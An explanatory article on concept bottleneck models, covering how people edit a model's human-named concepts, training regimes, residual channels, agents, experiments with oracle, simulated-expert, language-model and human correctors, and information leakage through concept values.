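# Steering AI Agents by Editing Human-Named Concepts

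## What a concept bottleneck is and how it is edited

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes its prediction in two steps. It first estimates a list of properties, called concepts, that people have named in advance, such as whether an x-ray shows a bone spur. It then computes its answer from those estimates. The layer that holds the estimates is called the bottleneck because all the information the answer uses from the input must pass through it. An ordinary image network instead goes from pixels to answer through thousands of internal numbers that nobody has given a meaning.

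The bottleneck is appealing because a person can read and overwrite the numbers in it. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can set that concept to "absent" and let the network recompute its diagnosis. This is called an edit, or an "intervention" in the research literature. An edit is simple to make, but it is much harder to ensure that it has the effect the person intended.

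In 2009 two research groups built systems that recognised faces and animals using named attributes, but ordinary networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) returned to the idea with modern networks, gave it its name and presented editing as its main advantage. The early systems also needed a person to label every training image with its attributes. Models trained to match pictures with text have since removed that requirement, as *CHOQOLATE* (2026) notes.

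### Two parts and one loss

A concept bottleneck model consists of a concept predictor, g, and a decision head, f. The concept predictor turns an input x into k numbers, one for each concept. The decision head turns those numbers into an output, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Each training example must include the input x, the correct output y and the true concept values c. After training, the model needs only x.

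Koh and colleagues built such models for two tasks. One grades arthritis from knee x-rays on a four-level scale, by way of ten clinical concepts such as the narrowing of the joint space. The other names the species of a photographed bird out of 200, by way of 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Their recipe for converting an ordinary network is short: shrink or widen one layer until it has exactly k units, then add a term to the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. For one example the loss is

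task loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ × concept loss(g(x), c)

The task loss measures how far the output is from the correct one. The concept loss adds up how far each of the k concept estimates is from its true value. The weight λ sets how much the concept loss counts. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a layer of k units that are not tied to the k names.

Editing a predicted concept can change a network's answer only if the network computes the answer from that prediction. A common design instead computes the concepts and the answer as separate outputs from the same internal features. Such a network may output "bone spur: 0.9" accurately, but overwriting the 0.9 does not change the answer.

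### What the decision head receives in training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. The training method affects edits because it determines which concept values the head has learned to handle.

In independent training, the concept predictor learns to predict concepts from images, while the head separately learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. The two are combined only after training. The head is therefore trained only on true values, which are 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no concept, but in use it receives the predictor's estimates, such as 0.1 or 0.7, including any mistakes.

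Sequential training trains the concept predictor first, freezes it, and then trains the head on its estimates. This lets the head adapt to the predictor's consistent errors. If the predictor regularly confuses grey wings with brown ones, the head can learn to put less weight on that distinction.

Joint training updates the concept predictor and the head together, using the combined loss above. The head again receives estimated concept values. This is the only regime in which the task loss also updates the concept predictor, so the estimates can change to reduce the head's error.

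Before any edits, the joint model had the lowest error of the three bottleneck models on birds, at 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training. An ordinary network had an error of 17.5%. On the x-rays, all three bottleneck models did about as well as the ordinary network or slightly better, so predicting through concepts does not necessarily reduce accuracy.

An edit usually puts a true concept value into the head's input. An independently trained head has been trained on true values. A sequentially or jointly trained head has instead been trained on estimates, whose distribution generally differs from that of the true values, so an edit may produce a combination of values that never occurred in its training.

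### Editing a number

Take a driving agent with two concepts, red_light and pedestrian, each a number between 0 and 1. Its decision head brakes whenever

2 × red_light + 3 × pedestrian − 1

is above zero. At a crossing the concept predictor outputs 0.1 for red_light and 0.05 for pedestrian. The score is 0.2 + 0.15 − 1 = −0.65, and the agent drives on. A passenger can see that the light is in fact red and sets red_light to 1. The score becomes 2 + 0.15 − 1 = 1.15, and the agent brakes.

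The image and the concept predictor are unchanged. Only the head has run again, with one number changed. Because this head is a weighted sum, we can calculate the effect of the edit in advance by multiplying the concept's weight by the change in its value. Here that is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, whatever the value of pedestrian. Any red_light value above 0.425 would have been enough. This rule doesn't work for a head with several layers, because the effect of one concept can depend on all the others.

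This toy example is close to real ones. In *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) trained models on frames from driving videos, with 21 concepts such as "Traffic light is green" and four possible actions (forward, stop, left and right).

An edit changes only a value inside the model, and it can improve the model's prediction even when the concept doesn't cause the outcome. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Reducing the swelling would not cure the patient, but correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its estimate of the arthritis.

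In most experiments, a program with access to the true labels supplies the values instead of a person. This is an oracle edit. The oracle may correct all the concepts, or it may make a partial edit, which corrects some and leaves the rest as predicted. For birds, Koh and colleagues edit related concepts as a group, so when the oracle corrects the wing colour, it sets "red wing", "black wing" and all the other wing colours together.

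The predictor commonly produces a probability for each concept, which the designer can pass to the head unchanged or first round to 0 or 1. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the unrounded values soft and the rounded ones hard. Soft values keep the predictor's uncertainty, which is sometimes useful to the head, but they also allow leakage, meaning they can carry information that the concept's name does not describe.

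Some models pass on the logit instead, the raw score from which the probability is computed. Logits make training easier, but they are more awkward to edit because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, which can't be entered into the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues therefore used the 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". They called this choice ad hoc and suspected that it made edits less effective.

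### Editing a vector

A single number is a narrow container. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept a whole vector, a list of numbers, and did it in a way that still permits edits. For every concept the network computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", along with a probability p that the concept is present. The head receives the mixture

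p × present vector + (1 − p) × absent vector

Suppose the present vector for red_light is (4, 1), the absent vector is (0, 2) and p is 0.1. The mixture is (0.4, 1.9), nearly the absent vector. Setting p to 1 changes the mixture to (4, 1). The editor still only answers a yes-or-no question and never looks at the new vector that the head receives.

The model computes both vectors from the image, so the vector for "present" differs from one street to another. The extra room in the vector helps accuracy when the named concepts leave something out, but it also lets the vector hold a lot of information besides whether the concept is present.

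Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added a training step that later work has widely adopted. For each concept, with probability 0.25, they replaced the predicted p with the true value before passing it to the head. This trained the head on edited inputs, and the finished model responded to edits much better than the same model trained without this step.

A variant called ProbCBM handles an edit by inserting a learned vector for "present" or "absent", which training matches to its concept detector. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of synthetic benchmarks, found that these two vectors are nearly identical when the detector cannot recognise the concept at all. Swapping one for the other then does little to correct the model, even though this is the kind of concept a person would most want to correct.

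### The residual channel

A strict bottleneck's performance is limited by its list of concepts. The driving agent above has no concept for a stalled lorry, so no setting of red_light and pedestrian can signal to its head that one is blocking the road. A concept set is complete if the input provides no further information about the correct output once all the true concept values are known, written I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, where X is the input, Y the output and C the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept sets rarely meet this condition, since labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant property beforehand.

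The usual remedy is a residual channel, which computes extra unnamed numbers from the input and passes them to the decision head alongside the concepts. Sawada and Nakamura used nine such numbers with their 21 driving concepts. They reasoned that people, too, decide partly on grounds they cannot put into words.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) measured how much the residual channel improves accuracy. They used a dataset of 50 animal classes and kept only nine of its 85 concepts. A strict bottleneck with hard concepts then classified 68.2% of images correctly. Even a linear head given the true values of the nine concepts reached only 76.2%. Adding 20 residual numbers to the bottleneck raised accuracy to 91.8%, close to the 92.5% of an ordinary network.

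In the same test on birds, which kept 22 of 112 concepts, the residual channel raised accuracy from 47.9% to 68.2%. This result is less clear, because a linear head given the true values of those 22 concepts would have reached 84.9%. The strict model's errors therefore came largely from inaccurate concept estimates, which the residual channel partly compensated for.

The drawback is that editing a concept does not change the residual channel. For example, a residual term added to the braking agent's score might be −1.5 at the crossing, perhaps because the cars alongside are moving, which went with green lights in the training data. The score before the edit is then −2.15. Setting red_light to 1 still adds 1.8, but this only raises the score to −0.35, so the agent drives through the red light even though the concept is set correctly. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a direct path from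 input to output may contain its own implicit version of the concept, making it impossible to cleanly edit the concept alone.

Experiments support the warning. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that edits barely changed the accuracy of models that mixed named concepts with many unnamed units. A larger residual channel can make edits much less effective. With 20 residual numbers and ordinary training, the bird model of Marcou and colleagues still became more accurate as an oracle corrected its concepts. With 500, accuracy stayed almost flat however many concepts the oracle corrected, although the concept estimates were about as good as with 20.

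Designers have several ways to keep edits effective when a model has a residual channel. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) switches the whole channel off at random during training so that the head cannot come to depend on it. Marcou and colleagues instead added a term to the loss, which is the task loss computed after every concept has been set to its true value. Their model also learns how each residual number tends to vary with each concept, and when someone edits a concept, it shifts the residual numbers accordingly. With the extra loss term, the model with 500 residual numbers responded to corrections about as strongly as the one with 20. Edits can therefore be effective in a model with a residual channel, but ordinary training does not ensure that they will be.

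### From labels to actions

The design also allows outputs other than labels, such as an agent's actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, without being told the correct action. At each step it observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the function that maps observations to actions, to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode. Most algorithms give later rewards somewhat less weight than immediate ones.

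*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) writes a policy with a bottleneck as π(s) = f(g(s)), where s is the state. This is the classifier's formula with actions in place of labels, and an edit is the same operation. The loss also has the same form. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) adds λ times the concept loss to whatever reward-based loss the learning algorithm uses.

The joint, sequential and independent training regimes also have counterparts for agents. Joint training adds the two losses together. Ye and colleagues used sequential training, freezing the concept predictor while the head learned to act, and repeated the cycle several times because an agent reaches new states as it improves. They also trained agents on true concept values, as in independent training, to measure the return a perfect concept predictor would allow.

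For a policy, completeness means that the concepts distinguish any states that require different actions. This is necessary because a head without a residual channel gives the same output for states with the same concept values. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the concepts a policy needs depend on the long-run consequences of its actions. In a game where a key opens a door, the door's location is a useful concept only if the agent can get the key first.

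Agents, like classifiers, get residual channels when their concepts leave out information they need, and the drawback is the same. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) note that an operator can overwrite their robots' concept layer but not the residual layer, so errors in the residual layer persist. An agent's edited action also helps create the situation in which it next acts, so the effects of repeated edits can accumulate.

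### What an edit may be asked to do

Saying that an edit "works" can mean quite different things, the weakest being that the output changes. *Prism* (2026) tests for this in an agent that plays Go, whose bottleneck assigns one concept to each position. The experiment replaced that concept with each of five alternatives in 500 positions, 2,500 edits in all, and counted how often the chosen move changed. Such a count can show that the head uses the concept layer. It can't show whether the new moves make sense, and nobody can tell from a label like "C16" what moves to expect.

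A stricter requirement is that an edit change the output in the direction the concept's name implies. Setting red_light to 1, for example, should make braking more likely. But suppose training gave red_light a weight of −2 in the head instead of +2. With red_light at 0.1 and pedestrian at 0.9, the score is 1.5 and the agent brakes. Setting red_light to 1 lowers the score to −0.3, so the agent accelerates towards the pedestrian, which is the opposite of what the editor intended.

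*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a control experiment that tests whether the concept names matter. The experiment first raised the values of the concepts that labels marked as present in each image. It then shuffled the match between labels and concepts, so that each image had as many raised values as before, but for the wrong concepts. The benefit depended on the correct match, so raising an arbitrary set of values would not have helped.

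Users mostly want a better result, such as a more accurate diagnosis or a higher return for an agent. Espinosa Zarlenga defines "intervenability" along these lines, by whether accuracy rises as an oracle corrects more concepts. Most studies of classifiers report this measure.

An edit can set a concept to its correct value, change the output as intended, and still lead to a bad action if the list lacks a concept the task needs. For example, the red light at a crossing may govern only the turning lane while the agent is going straight on. A red light is in view, so 1 is the correct value for red_light, but the agent then brakes in the middle of moving traffic. Unless the list includes the concept "this light applies to my lane", a more accurate red_light can make the driving worse. *Measuring What Matters* found something similar on a robotics task. Correcting concepts made most models more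 accurate when the concept list was good, but could make them less accurate when an automated method had supplied the list.

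## Correcting the concepts of image classifiers

### The first experiments

Koh and colleagues took their x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that followed people who had knee arthritis or were at risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 images of single knees from 4,172 patients. Its ten concepts describe the severity of joint space narrowing, bone spurs and bone hardening in different parts of the knee. The researchers dropped eight rarer signs, such as cysts, because too few x-rays showed them.

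Each model estimates the arthritis grade as a number from 0 to 3. The root mean square error is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the correct grade. Before any edits, the error was 0.418 for the sequential and joint models, 0.435 for the independent model and 0.441 for an ordinary network. An oracle then corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on a separate set of images. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error to about 0.3.

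As one would expect, the effect of edits depended on how the model was trained. The independent model was slightly worse than the other two bottleneck models before edits, but it was the best once the oracle had corrected all ten concepts, because its head had learned from true concept values. A joint model whose loss gave the concepts very little weight got slightly worse when corrected. Edits also helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced their three-layer head with a simple weighted sum. This happened even with the independent model, whose concept predictor was unaffected by the change, and they could not explain why.

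For most of the x-ray concepts, the "true" value is one radiologist's reading, whereas two radiologists read the grade and a third settled certain disagreements. So the oracle mostly supplied one person's judgements, and these still helped. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but added that only a study with people could show it.

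The way these signs were recorded may make the result look better than it is. Radiologists assessed most of them only in patients who had reached a certain grade of arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, the dataset contains zeros, on the assumption that the signs were absent. A zero can therefore mean that the patient was too healthy to need a closer look, which gives the head information about the grade itself.

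The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs. The concept predictor got only about 3% of the attributes wrong, but with 112 attributes this is three or four mistakes per photograph. The oracle corrected groups of related attributes in random order. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected, and the independent model again benefited most. Koh and colleagues suspected that logits make edits less effective, so they also trained a joint model whose head received probabilities instead. Its error before edits was higher, at 22.4% instead of 19.9%, but corrections helped it more than the joint model that used logits.

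The labels in the bird experiment also made correction easier. The original attribute labels came from crowdworkers and were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as black-winged. The "true" concepts therefore describe the species, and an oracle that supplies all of them nearly gives the head the species label. Koh and colleagues called the results optimistic because birds of the same species differ and experts make mistakes.

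*Measuring What Matters* includes a harder version of the bird task, with 25 of the species and the raw labels for each photograph. A plain bottleneck's accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6% when the oracle corrected all 312 attributes, but only to 42.5% with up to ten corrections. These figures come from a single training run, but they suggest that improving accuracy on birds can take a great many corrections when the labels describe individual photographs rather than whole species. Corrections helped more on a dataset of skin lesions, where clinicians had labelled seven concepts and up to five corrections raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%.

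### Which concept to correct first

If a person must answer dozens of questions about a bird to correct a classifier, they could just as easily look the bird up in a field guide. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared several rules for choosing which concepts to correct first. The baseline was the random order that Koh and colleagues had used for birds.

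The simplest rule starts with the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. This needs no extra computation, but it can waste a question, since the most uncertain concept may be one the head hardly uses.

Another rule takes the head into account by calculating how much the prediction would change, on average, if someone supplied the answer. For a concept with predicted probability p, the score is

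(1 − p) × D(prediction if absent, current prediction) + p × D(prediction if present, current prediction)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a model gives a bird a 60% chance of being a crow and a 40% chance of being a raven, and gives the concept "fan-shaped tail" a probability of 0.8. Setting the concept to "present" would raise the chance of a crow to 70% (D ≈ 0.02), and setting it to "absent" would lower the chance to 20% (D ≈ 0.33). The score is 0.2 × 0.33 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 0.08. A concept that doesn't affect the head's output scores zero, however uncertain the model is about it.

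On the bird data, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when starting with the most uncertain concepts. The expected-change rule did best on SkinCon, a dataset of skin conditions, though its lead over random order was smaller. This rule runs the head 2k + 2 times for k concepts, or 226 times for the birds. Shin and colleagues say this is normally trivial compared with the cost of an expert's time.

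The comparison of 43 with 12 exaggerates how many questions a person would save, because it treats "red wing" and "black wing" as separate questions. When one answer settled a whole group of attributes, random order required asking about 11 of the 28 groups and the uncertainty rule required 7, which is still a useful saving. Another rule, which ranked concepts by their current contribution to the prediction, beat random order on single attributes but not on groups.

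Shin and colleagues also tried correcting the concepts with the largest errors first. This worked exceptionally well, but it requires knowing the true values beforehand, so it mainly shows how much the rules for choosing concepts could improve.

### Correctors that make mistakes

*Measuring What Matters* tests what happens when the corrector, unlike an oracle, can be wrong. A model must sort drawings of invented robots into "Glorps" and "Drents" by their body parts. A program draws the robots and assigns their labels, so the researchers know every true concept value. The model uses a plain bottleneck, with a head trained on true concept values. The bottleneck has seven concepts, such as whether the robot has antennae.

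The benchmark compares three correctors: an oracle, a simulated expert, and a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The simulated expert is a program that gives the correct answer 80% of the time on every concept. The language model answers questions about a picture of the robot and is also right about 80% of the time overall. Its picture is 224 pixels wide, while the bottleneck's is only 32 pixels wide.

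The researchers tested two labelling rules. Under the balanced rule, Glorps and Drents are equally common and the label depends on many body parts. Under the rare-class rule, a robot is a Drent only if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees, so 87.5% of robots are Glorps. A selection rule picks the concepts whose correction is most likely to change the label, and corrects none of a robot's concepts if that chance is 20% or less. The table gives the accuracy of the plain bottleneck.

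| Corrector | Balanced rule, at most one concept | Balanced rule, all concepts | Rare-class rule, at most one concept | Rare-class rule, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Oracle | 91.8% | 92.0% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.0% | 89.8% | 90.6% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.6% | 84.7% | 87.5% |

The balanced results are a better guide than the rare-class results. On the rare-class task, a program that called every robot a Glorp would score 87.5%. The uncorrected bottleneck scores lower than that, and the language model's corrections only raise it to the same score. The oracle's gain of more than 11 points, with at most one correction per robot, is therefore less impressive than it looks. The balanced results also average ten training runs instead of four.

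Under the balanced rule, the expert's corrections help and the language model's make things slightly worse, although the two are about equally accurate overall. The difference comes from one concept, whether the robot has knees. Knees are so hard to see at 32 pixels that the concept predictor is right about them only half the time, so this concept needs correcting most often. The language model is also right about knees only half the time, while the expert is right 80% of the time.

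The researchers confirmed this by swapping only the two correctors' answers about knees. With at most one correction, accuracy with the language model as corrector rose from 83.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy with the expert fell from 88.6% to 84.0%. Swapping the answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. A newer language model might well judge knees correctly. But the usefulness of any corrector, human or machine, depends on its accuracy on the concepts that the predictor gets wrong, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to that.

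The expert's results also get worse with more corrections, falling from 88.6% to 86.0% under the balanced rule. The likely reason is that the expert is less accurate than the predictor on some concepts. An expert who is right 80% of the time cuts the error rate on knees from 50% to 20%, but raises it from 5% to 20% on a concept that the predictor already gets right 95% of the time. A fallible corrector should therefore correct only the concepts on which it is more reliable than the model, so someone has to measure the reliability of both on each concept.

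### What a perfect corrector cannot fix

Even an oracle can only correct the concepts on the list. In another version of the robot task, the list has six foot shapes instead of the general distinction between pointed and flat feet, as if annotators had written down only the shapes they had seen. In the test set, 40% of the robots have a foot shape that is not on the list. After the oracle corrected every concept, the plain bottleneck was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. An ordinary network with no concepts or corrections was right on 88% overall.

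The head can also make a correction useless. The true labelling rule gives knees a negative weight, so they count against a robot being a Glorp. A designer who didn't know this might reasonably forbid a negative weight, since both kinds of robot can have knees. When the researchers imposed this constraint, training set the weight to zero. The bottleneck was then more accurate before corrections, because it no longer used a concept it could not predict reliably. But correcting every concept now added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the constraint. A designer who compared the models only on accuracy before corrections would therefore have chosen the one that gained least from them.

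A sudoku task in the same benchmark shows a subtler problem with the head. The model checks whether a completed board is valid, using 27 concepts that record whether each row, column and block contains all nine digits. It must be right on 99% of the boards it decides, and it passes undecided boards to a person, who verifies concepts one by one. With the plain bottleneck, about 42% of those boards remained undecided even after the person had verified all 27 concepts.

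This happened because the head, a weighted sum, had not fully learned that any broken constraint makes a board invalid. Given the true concepts of a board with two broken constraints, it still gave a 0.89 probability that the board was valid. Checking everything could therefore take more work than it saved. Net of the person's effort, the model took over 79.8% of the work with no checks, 81.9% with up to three checks per board and 74.5% with all checks, although these averages varied widely between training runs.

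ProbCBM, whose "present" and "absent" vectors can end up nearly identical, fails for another reason. It represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, computed from the image, so that it can express uncertainty. Edits insert one of the two vectors, which training fits to the concept detector and not directly to the label. If the detector gives the same output for robots with and without knees, nothing in this training makes the two vectors differ.

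This made ProbCBM almost useless to an editor under the rare-class rule, where the detector did no better than chance on two of the three concepts that decide the label. Without corrections, the model classified every robot as a Glorp and scored 87.5%. The score was still 87.5% when the oracle corrected at most one concept, and 87.2% when it corrected up to three. Only correcting all the concepts raised the score noticeably, to 91.6%.

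Concept embedding models also have two vectors per concept, but their accuracy rose from 86.4% to 93.2% with at most one correction and to 95.9% with all corrections. Their training includes random edits, so the task loss pushes the two vectors apart whenever the difference helps to predict the label. This separation occurs even for a concept that the detector can't recognise. Other models respond weakly to edits because of leakage, which means that the head has come to rely on information in the concept values that an edit removes.

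### People as correctors

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested bottlenecks with 705 people recruited online. About half judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and the others told two species of sparrow apart in photographs. The bottleneck for each task had six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds.

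The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions. The first group worked without help, and the second saw only the model's answer. The third also saw which concepts the model had detected, and the fourth could change those concepts and watch the answer update. Everyone classified ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The researchers chose the items so that the model was correct on eight. The person always gave the final answer, so the results measure the person's accuracy, not the model's.

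On the emails, people were right 76% of the time without help, 81% with the model's answer, and 83% with the concepts, whether or not they could edit them. On the sparrows, they were right 73% of the time without help, 79% with the model's answer, 82% when they could see the concepts, and 83% when they could also edit them. In both tasks, people who could edit the concepts were not significantly more accurate than people who could only see them, and were only slightly more accurate than the model alone, which would have scored 80%.

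Seeing the concepts helped people avoid some of the model's mistakes. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw its concepts but could not edit them were right 68% of the time.

People mostly edited in the right places, but they made few edits. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. On the emails, they changed 22% and 9%, respectively. About a third of the people who could edit never did. People introduced few errors but left most of the model's errors in place, whereas the simulated expert in the robot benchmark answers every question it gets.

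Editing may have helped the people who used it on the sparrows. They were right on 88% of the photographs where they made at least one edit and on 79% of the others. Excluding people who never edited, accuracy in the editing condition was 86%, just significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the model's answer. But people who chose to edit may have been more careful, which weakens this comparison.

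Bogani and colleagues reply that removing the non-editors made no such difference on the emails, so carefulness probably isn't the whole explanation. They may be right, but careful people also have more to gain when concepts are easy to check, as a striped chest is compared with "time pressure". On the emails, people were no more accurate when they edited (82%) than when they didn't (83%).

Editing also seems to have slightly lowered people's opinion of the model. In both tasks, people who had edited rated the model lower on one question, whether it could outperform a human novice, than people who saw only its answer. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

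### Whether the names matter

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* tests whether the concept names matter by comparing edits based on correct labels with edits based on shuffled ones. It uses the bird photographs and ImageNet, a collection of everyday images in 1,000 classes. The model computes concept values for the image and for each class name, then predicts the class whose values best match the image's. An edit adds a fixed amount to the image's value for every concept that the labels mark as present.

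With the correct labels, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on birds. With the shuffled labels, it was 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on birds. Edits using the correct labels fixed 41% of the model's errors on ImageNet and broke 2.7% of its correct answers, while on birds they fixed 61% and broke 9.9%. Adding four times as much left both models less accurate than before editing.

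The correct labels clearly helped, but they may have contained a hint about the answer. The researchers produced their labels with an object detector, and for each training image they had it check only for concepts that a language model had listed for the image's true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, the edit could only raise concepts listed for the true class. The oracle in the first bird experiments would have had the same kind of help from the species-wide attributes.

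Another result in the paper suggests that such a hint could raise accuracy substantially. Deleting every concept outside the list for the true class, without adding any information about the image, raised accuracy on ImageNet from 81.9% to 86.5%, which is most of the gain that the edits achieved. Shuffling the labels removes both the hint and the correct names, so the control cannot separate their effects.

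## How concepts carry information their names do not describe

A jointly trained driving agent might have a red_light concept but none for the state of the road. Cars take longer to stop in the wet, so the agent does better if it brakes early on wet roads. At a red light, its concept predictor could output 0.80 when the road is dry and 0.99 when it is wet. The decision head could then learn to brake when the value is above 0.5, and to brake early when it is above 0.9.

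Anyone who checks the concept predictor will find nothing wrong, because both values round to 1 and the light really is red. But suppose a passenger on a dry road notices the 0.80 and changes it to 1 because the light is plainly red. The passenger only means to confirm that the light is red, but a value of 1 also signals rain, so the agent brakes early.

A different rule for choosing the number would not help, because no value tells the agent that the light is red without also indicating whether the road is wet. Koh and colleagues, for example, used the 95th percentile of the training values. If more than 5% of the training frames show a red light on a wet road, that percentile is 0.99, and every edit signals a wet road. If fewer do, but more than 5% show a red light overall, it is 0.80, and an edit made in the rain signals a dry road.

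Joint training can produce such a code because the code adds very little to the total loss. The usual concept loss for a yes-or-no concept is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gives to the correct answer. When the light is red, an output of 0.80 gives a loss of 0.22 and an output of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. Using 0.80 to mark dry roads therefore adds 0.21 to the concept loss, which training multiplies by λ. With λ at 0.01, a weight researchers have used for the bird photographs, the code adds about 0.002 to the total loss. If braking early in the wet lowers the task loss by more than that, training will tend to produce the code.

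### Models that did too well

In 2021 two research groups found leakage in trained models. Both built bottlenecks that should have carried too little information for good predictions, but the models still predicted well.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, took the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used and trained separate models for each of the ten concepts, with only that concept in the bottleneck. One sign of arthritis can't determine the grade, so a model that passes on only that sign should predict the grade poorly. For comparison, they gave a head the true value of the same concept. The table shows the root mean square error in the grade, averaged over five training runs.

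| What the head receives | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Estimates, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Estimates, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, each of the ten concept estimates predicted the grade better than the concept's true value did. The best of these one-concept models was about as accurate as the ordinary network that Koh and colleagues had trained. A number labelled as one sign of arthritis had in effect become an estimate of the grade, so correcting it would replace that estimate with the severity of a single sign.

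Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that sequential and independent training did not have this problem, since neither lets the task loss influence the concept predictor. Their results support this less clearly for sequential training, whose error was 0.02 to 0.09 lower than the error with true values for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the tenth.

They also made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a value. Even with independent training, the value for "wing pattern" on the bird photographs depended on the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" did not pick out the leg. The maps are weaker evidence than the x-ray test, and the researchers doubted that existing saliency methods suit bottleneck models. The bird labels also describe the species, so a predictor can get the leg colour right by recognising the species from its head.

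Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without joint training. Their task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every remaining image. A head that received the true concept values would be right only half the time, but after sequential training on the predicted probabilities, the head was right 69% of the time.

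This is possible because a probability depends on how far an image lies from the predictor's boundary between "4" and "not a 4". A 9 that resembles a 4 might get 0.02, while a 0 might get 0.001. Both values mean "not a 4", but the difference between them helps the head predict the digit. In the experiment, the values for "is a 4" correlated strongly (−0.72) with the direction along which the images vary most. A classifier given only an image's position along that direction distinguishes odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

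How much information reaches the head also depends on design details that have nothing to do with the concepts. In an artificial task, the true concepts were enough to predict the label 74.5% of the time. A head given unrestricted concept estimates reached 95.9% accuracy, and one given estimates limited to between 0 and 1 reached 89.5%. This difference may help explain why Koh and colleagues found that edits helped a jointly trained bird model more when its head received probabilities instead of logits.

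Leaving a necessary concept off the list makes leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues trained models to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive. Each concept recorded whether one of the numbers was positive, but one model had only two of the three concepts. The true values of those two concepts determine the answer when they agree, which happens half the time. When they disagree, both answers are equally likely, so a head using only those values would be right 75% of the time. The jointly trained bottleneck was right more than 90% of the time.

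Its two concept values also contained information about the third number. Given one random example in which the third number was positive and one in which it was not, either concept value alone was enough to tell which was which about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A residual channel, like the one in the robot policy of Zabounidis and colleagues, gives the missing information a place of its own, but this may not solve the problem. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one unnamed number to the bottleneck, the figure fell only from about 75% to 69%, and what that number contained varied between training runs. Even with all three concepts on the list, each concept's value revealed something about the others, with figures of 63% to 67%.

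### Two kinds of leakage

Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually expressed in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose that half of all frames show a red light and that, independently, half of all roads are wet. The correct action is to drive on if there is no red light. If there is one, the correct action is to brake late on a dry road and early on a wet one. Before we know anything about a frame, our uncertainty about the correct action is 1.5 bits. The true value of red_light removes 1 bit. The remaining half bit is the uncertainty between braking early and late, which are equally likely in the half of frames with a red light. But the predicted value at a red light is 0.80 or 0.99 depending on whether the road is wet, so it removes all 1.5 bits, and the extra half bit is called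 leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two kinds. In task leakage, a concept's representation contains more information about the correct output than the true concept does. Writing Ĉᵢ for the representation of concept i, Cᵢ for its true value and Y for the output, this means

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

The half bit of information about braking is one example. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives another, a model that predicts that a person is male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

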